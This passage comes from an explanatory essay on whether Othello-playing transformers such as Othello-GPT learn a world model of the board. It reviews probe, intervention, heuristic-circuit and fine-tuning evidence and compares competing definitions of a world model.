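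Expert games also provide less information about the rules than the same number of random games. Random players eventually try every legal move in a common position, including terrible ones, while experts repeat the same openings and leave most legal moves untried. Even a much larger collection of expert games would provide little information about moves that experts never make, so the problem of having too little data is partly a problem of the kind of data.

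Evidence from other domains is mixed on whether more purposeful data would help. The taxi model trained with simulated traffic had 31 million sequences, over ten times as many as the shortest-route model, but scored about as poorly on the sequence tests. But Balogh and Jelasity's chess model trained on 16 million human games withstood a random opponent far better than their model trained on 10 million random games. This suggests that a large set of human games can teach a model the rules of chess fairly well.

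Yuan and Søgaard, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), extended the Othello experiments to seven language models, from GPT-2 and T5 to newer ones such as Mistral and Qwen2.5. They trained the models on both human and random games and reported up to 99% accuracy in unsupervised grounding, or matching a model's internal features to the board without labelled examples. This makes it less likely that board representations are peculiar to one small network. But 99% is the best score, and it measures only how well the features match the board, so a model could reach it and still fail Vafa's compression test.

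A direct test would require training two more networks with Othello-GPT's architecture, one on 112,000 random games and the other on 20 million games between strong players, which an Othello program could generate. If the first network failed like the championship model, a shortage of data would be enough to explain the failure. If the second network still predicted illegal moves after detours, the kind of games would have to be part of the explanation. Neither Li and colleagues nor Vafa and colleagues trained such a pair.

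## Whether a readable board amounts to a world model

A probe can read about nine in ten squares from the championship model's activations, yet the model fails the sequence tests. Whether this amounts to a world model depends on which of three claims people mean. The first is that the activations contain the board in a readable form, the second is that the network uses this board to choose its moves, and the third, the most demanding, is that it also relies on the board when it learns something new.

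Probes test only whether the board can be read from the network, and interventions test only whether the network uses it. Sequence tests examine only the network's moves, so the synthetic model's near-perfect scores on them show that its moves depend on the board almost exactly as the rules require, but not that they depend on the particular representation the probes found. All three methods test a network with fixed weights, so none can show what the network would rely on when learning a new task.

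### What probes leave open

A linear probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) picked random points on a square, converted each point's two coordinates into 256 wave-like signals, and fed these to a small network with random weights. Once the network had about 100 hidden units, a linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly. Given enough random combinations of the input, some weighted sum of them will come close to almost any smooth quantity.

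This is less of a worry for Othello-GPT. Linear probes did badly on an untrained network of the same design, and the trained model's activations reveal much more of the board than Garg's record of who played where does in the relative encoding.

The harder problem is that many things are readable at once. Probes on the synthetic model can recover relative colour, absolute colour and the discs that the latest move flipped. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes can also separate legal moves from illegal ones, and distinguish kinds of violation such as playing on a filled square or out of turn. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that when several states are readable, a probe cannot show which the network uses. The same limit applies to the seven language models in which Yuan and Søgaard found board features.

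Interventions, including those by Hazineh and colleagues, address part of this objection, because editing the board representation changes the predicted moves to match. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the synthetic model contains a second copy of the board. They removed the directions that a linear probe used for each square in the sixth layer, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three answers. That layer therefore has no second linear copy, though it could have a nonlinear one.

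In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) studied networks that learned both ordinary Othello and a variant that removes trapped discs instead of flipping them and allows any move next to one of the player's own discs. Edits based on a probe for ordinary Othello steered play in the variant almost as well as edits based on the variant's own probe. The same kind of board representation thus supports two different rules for legal moves, which would be odd if it only encoded which moves are legal in Othello.

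### Many small rules

A network can use a board representation and still compute it in a messy way. In 2024, researchers who analyzed the model trained on synthetic games concluded that it had probably learned a "bag of heuristics". They found many independent rules and no sign of one compact algorithm. Each rule covered a small part of the board, and many were correct only most of the time.

Finding the empty squares is the easy part. As *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* explains, the network only has to keep track of which moves have appeared, and attention heads in the first layer pass this information to later positions. Colours are harder because of flips. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one rule for them. A4 is on the edge of the board, and B4, C4 and D4 run inward from it. If a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are both filled, a neuron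 in the second layer shifts the network's reading of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". (It is now the opponent's turn, so the discs of the player who took A4 count as "yours".)

The rule is sensible because a move at A4 often traps discs along this line, but the move may instead trap them along the edge or a diagonal. In 13 of 50 games, B4 or C4 was not "yours" after the move at A4. In six of these, one of the squares was empty, and the neuron correctly stayed off. In the other seven, the neuron fired wrongly because B4 or C4 belonged to the player whose turn was next. Later layers corrected every error, by the fifth layer at the latest.

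Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the neuron's activation from the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. With at most four questions in a row, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer.

They then tested whether the network depends on these neurons. For each square, they picked one line of discs that makes a move there legal and switched off the neurons whose trees matched it. For the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block, the move's probability fell below 1% of its former value in 7.7% of cases where that line made the move legal, and in 0.76% of cases where a different line did.

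The paper's abstract reports an effect roughly five to ten times that of the controls, which matches the results for these 48 squares on the strictest measures. Over all 60 squares, the ratio on the same measure is about four, and the average fall in probability is only about twice that in the controls. The network uses the neurons, but the move usually kept much of its probability even in the favourable cases, so other mechanisms must contribute.

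Other researchers have argued, in response to the 2024 finding, that a collection of local rules may be close to the best this architecture allows. A transformer cannot build each board from the finished previous one, because the early layers at move 30 cannot read the finished board for move 29, which exists only in the later layers. The network has to start with partial information and correct errors in later layers, much as it does when the A4 rule misfires.

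Othello-GPT also has to check all squares in parallel, so one general rule about trapping discs becomes a separate check for each square and direction. An ordinary Othello program makes similar local checks one after another, and only its source code looks compact. A neater method might still fit into Othello-GPT's eight layers. But a network that computes its board with local rules is still computing a board. The more serious question is how often those rules fail at the same time.

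### Learning something new

The 2025 paper by Vafa and his co-authors tests what a network relies on when it learns a new task. Their analogy is the step from Kepler, who could predict the paths of planets, to Newton, whose laws also applied to other problems. A network with a world model of Othello should likewise learn new facts about the board from a few examples. They call their method an inductive bias probe, although it does not read activations.

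They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, so that two move orders leading to the same board always had the same label. They made 100 datasets of 100 examples, with new random labels each time, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each. Every copy then predicted labels for the same held-out positions. Because the labels are random, no prediction for an unseen board is more correct than another, so the researchers measured how often the copies gave two positions the same answer:

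$$R = P\big(m_D(x)=m_D(x') \mid \varphi(x)=\varphi(x')\big),$$

$$D = 1 - P\big(m_D(x)=m_D(x') \mid \varphi(x)\neq\varphi(x')\big).$$

Here $m_D$ is the copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$, and $\varphi(x)$ is the board after the moves $x$. The first score is high if the copy gives the same answer for identical boards, and the second is high if its answers for different boards are unrelated. The researchers rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A copy that always answers 0 would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while one that answers at random would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

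Vafa and his colleagues tested a transformer and four types of network that carry a running summary from move to move, all pretrained on 20 million games to predict moves. The transformer had 12 layers, so it was not Othello-GPT itself, but its top predicted move was legal 99.9% of the time. They also ran the test on untrained networks for comparison.

| Network | Equal boards: untrained | Equal boards: pretrained | Different boards: untrained | Different boards: pretrained |
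|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Pretraining made the other four networks more consistent on equal boards, but not the transformer. It lowered every network's score for different boards, the transformer's most. A network that relied only on the board would always give equal boards the same answer. If the rescaling is linear, the pretrained transformer's score of 0.703 means that it did so about 85% of the time.

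Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal next moves. For the pretrained transformer, the different-boards score was 0.458 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for other pairs, and the other networks showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the whole board, the boards it got wrong often still had the right legal moves. This is consistent with the network keeping just enough of the board to predict the next move. But boards with the same legal moves may also resemble each other in other ways, and the researchers don't report the same comparison for untrained networks.

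Othello networks may learn to represent the whole board, which is more than the next move requires, partly because training also shapes their activations at each move to help predict later moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary six-layer Othello network with a "myopic" one, in which training shapes the activations at each move only for the immediate prediction. The myopic network represented the board much less well, but it also trained less stably and predicted moves less well.

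### How much the fine-tuning result shows

Random labels are an unusual test of whether a network uses the board. To get a perfect score, the network must treat two boards that differ by a single disc as unrelated. A network that represents the board square by square tends to give such boards the same answer, which lowers its score. One that responds to the exact move sequence without representing the board can score higher. The transformer's fall from 0.843 to 0.624 is therefore weak evidence that it ignores the board, but its failure to improve on equal boards is harder to reconcile with its using the board.

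The test positions also cover a very narrow range. They come from 210 ten-move openings, which all play the same moves in different orders and end on the same board. None comes from the middle or end of a game, when discs have flipped many times. The researchers chose these openings so that a network could not do well just by noticing which moves had occurred. But they also tested the positions along the way, 2,100 in total, and a tenth of these are the shared final board. A network could treat those alike just by recognizing that ten moves had been played, and could tell many other positions apart by the number of moves played. This may be why the untrained transformer did so well.

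The scores also depend heavily on the size of the datasets. When each dataset went from 10 to 500 examples, the pretrained transformer's score fell from 0.862 to 0.578 on equal boards and rose from 0.363 to 0.853 on different ones. The paper reports these variations only for pretrained networks, so it is unclear whether the comparison with untrained ones would change too.

The same paper's transfer results are much more favourable to pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned the networks to judge which colour has more discs, and the transformer's accuracy rose from 75.4% without pretraining to 95.6% with it. Accuracy also rose from 85.5% to 96.5% on whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and from 96.7% to 99.6% on a similar question about the edges. Counting each side's discs requires knowing which ones have flipped, so pretraining must have taught the transformer something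 about the board that carries over to new tasks.

Vafa and colleagues write that networks with better inductive-bias scores transfer better, citing correlations of 0.48 to 0.96 with accuracy on the three tasks, reported without a sign. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores gives nearly the same sizes, but all three are negative, meaning that networks with higher scores on the paper's combined measure tended to be less accurate on the new tasks. One outlier, the untrained RNN, accounts for much of the negative correlation, but the data still do not support the claim that higher scores predict better transfer.

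Experiments with city maps suggest that the new task itself matters. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers on seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 cities, identified only by number. A network trained on all seven developed an internal map of the world. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and trained the network on one kind of question about them at a time. After training on their distances, the network could not answer other kinds of question about them, but training on their angles helped with every kind. A network with a readable map may therefore fail to use it for new information, depending on the task used to teach it. Similarly, an Othello network might use its board to learn which colour leads, but not to learn arbitrary labels.

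### Two definitions of a world model

Kenneth Li and two of his original co-authors set out what they mean by the term three years after the first Othello-GPT paper. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define it by what a network represents internally. Let $w$ be a game in progress, $\alpha(w)$ the list of its moves, and $f_1$ the part of the network that turns those moves into activations. The network contains a world model if some simple function $g$, such as a linear probe, satisfies

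$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big) \approx \varphi(w),$$

where $\varphi(w)$ is a simplified description of the world, in this case the board. The authors write an exact equality but accept a good approximation.

This alone would allow trivial cases, so they add further conditions. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can read the board directly from the input. The comparison with Garg's move record supports the claim that the synthetic model meets this condition. A world model is "emergent" only if no simple function can read the board from the output. Othello seems to meet this condition too, because different boards can have the same legal moves, as they do after the openings D3 and C4.

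Finally, a world model is "causal" if it predicts some aspect of the network's output, such as which moves it treats as legal. If $f_2$ is the rest of the network, $h$ picks out that aspect and $\varphi_2$ derives it from the board, then for activations $z$,

$$h(f_2(z)) \approx \varphi_2(g(z)).$$

Interventions test this condition, which can hold even if the board does not determine everything the network does. Li and colleagues write that the Othello network also relies on "a variety of brittle heuristics", and that an approximate world model may explain only part of a network's behaviour.

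They contrast their definition with the 2024 sequence tests, which measure behaviour. They give the counterexample of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up each move sequence in a table. They see no use in calling this a model of the game, but a table listing every legal continuation in Othello would pass all of Vafa's sequence tests. They think arguments about world models are really about how a system works, and often about whether it will keep performing well beyond the test data. Detour tests measure one kind of this directly, while a probe gives only indirect evidence of it.

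The two approaches can also disagree about the championship model. Its board is partly readable, and edits to that board affect its moves. Whether this is enough for a world model depends on how good an approximation the definition requires and how simple the probe must be, both of which the authors leave to context. They cite approvingly an earlier study that accepted results well above chance but far from perfect. By that standard, the championship model could have a world model even though its compression precision is zero.

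Chawla and colleagues write that recent work has converged on the view that a world model is an internal representation from which the state of the world can be recovered. The 2025 fine-tuning paper instead describes a world model as a set of states and a rule that assigns each input to one of them. Under this definition, a network has learned the world model if it generalizes from new data according to those states. Li and colleagues require no such generalization. They also leave for later work whether a network represents the effects of actions, such as how a move changes the board, so a network can meet their definition without being able to work out what happens next.
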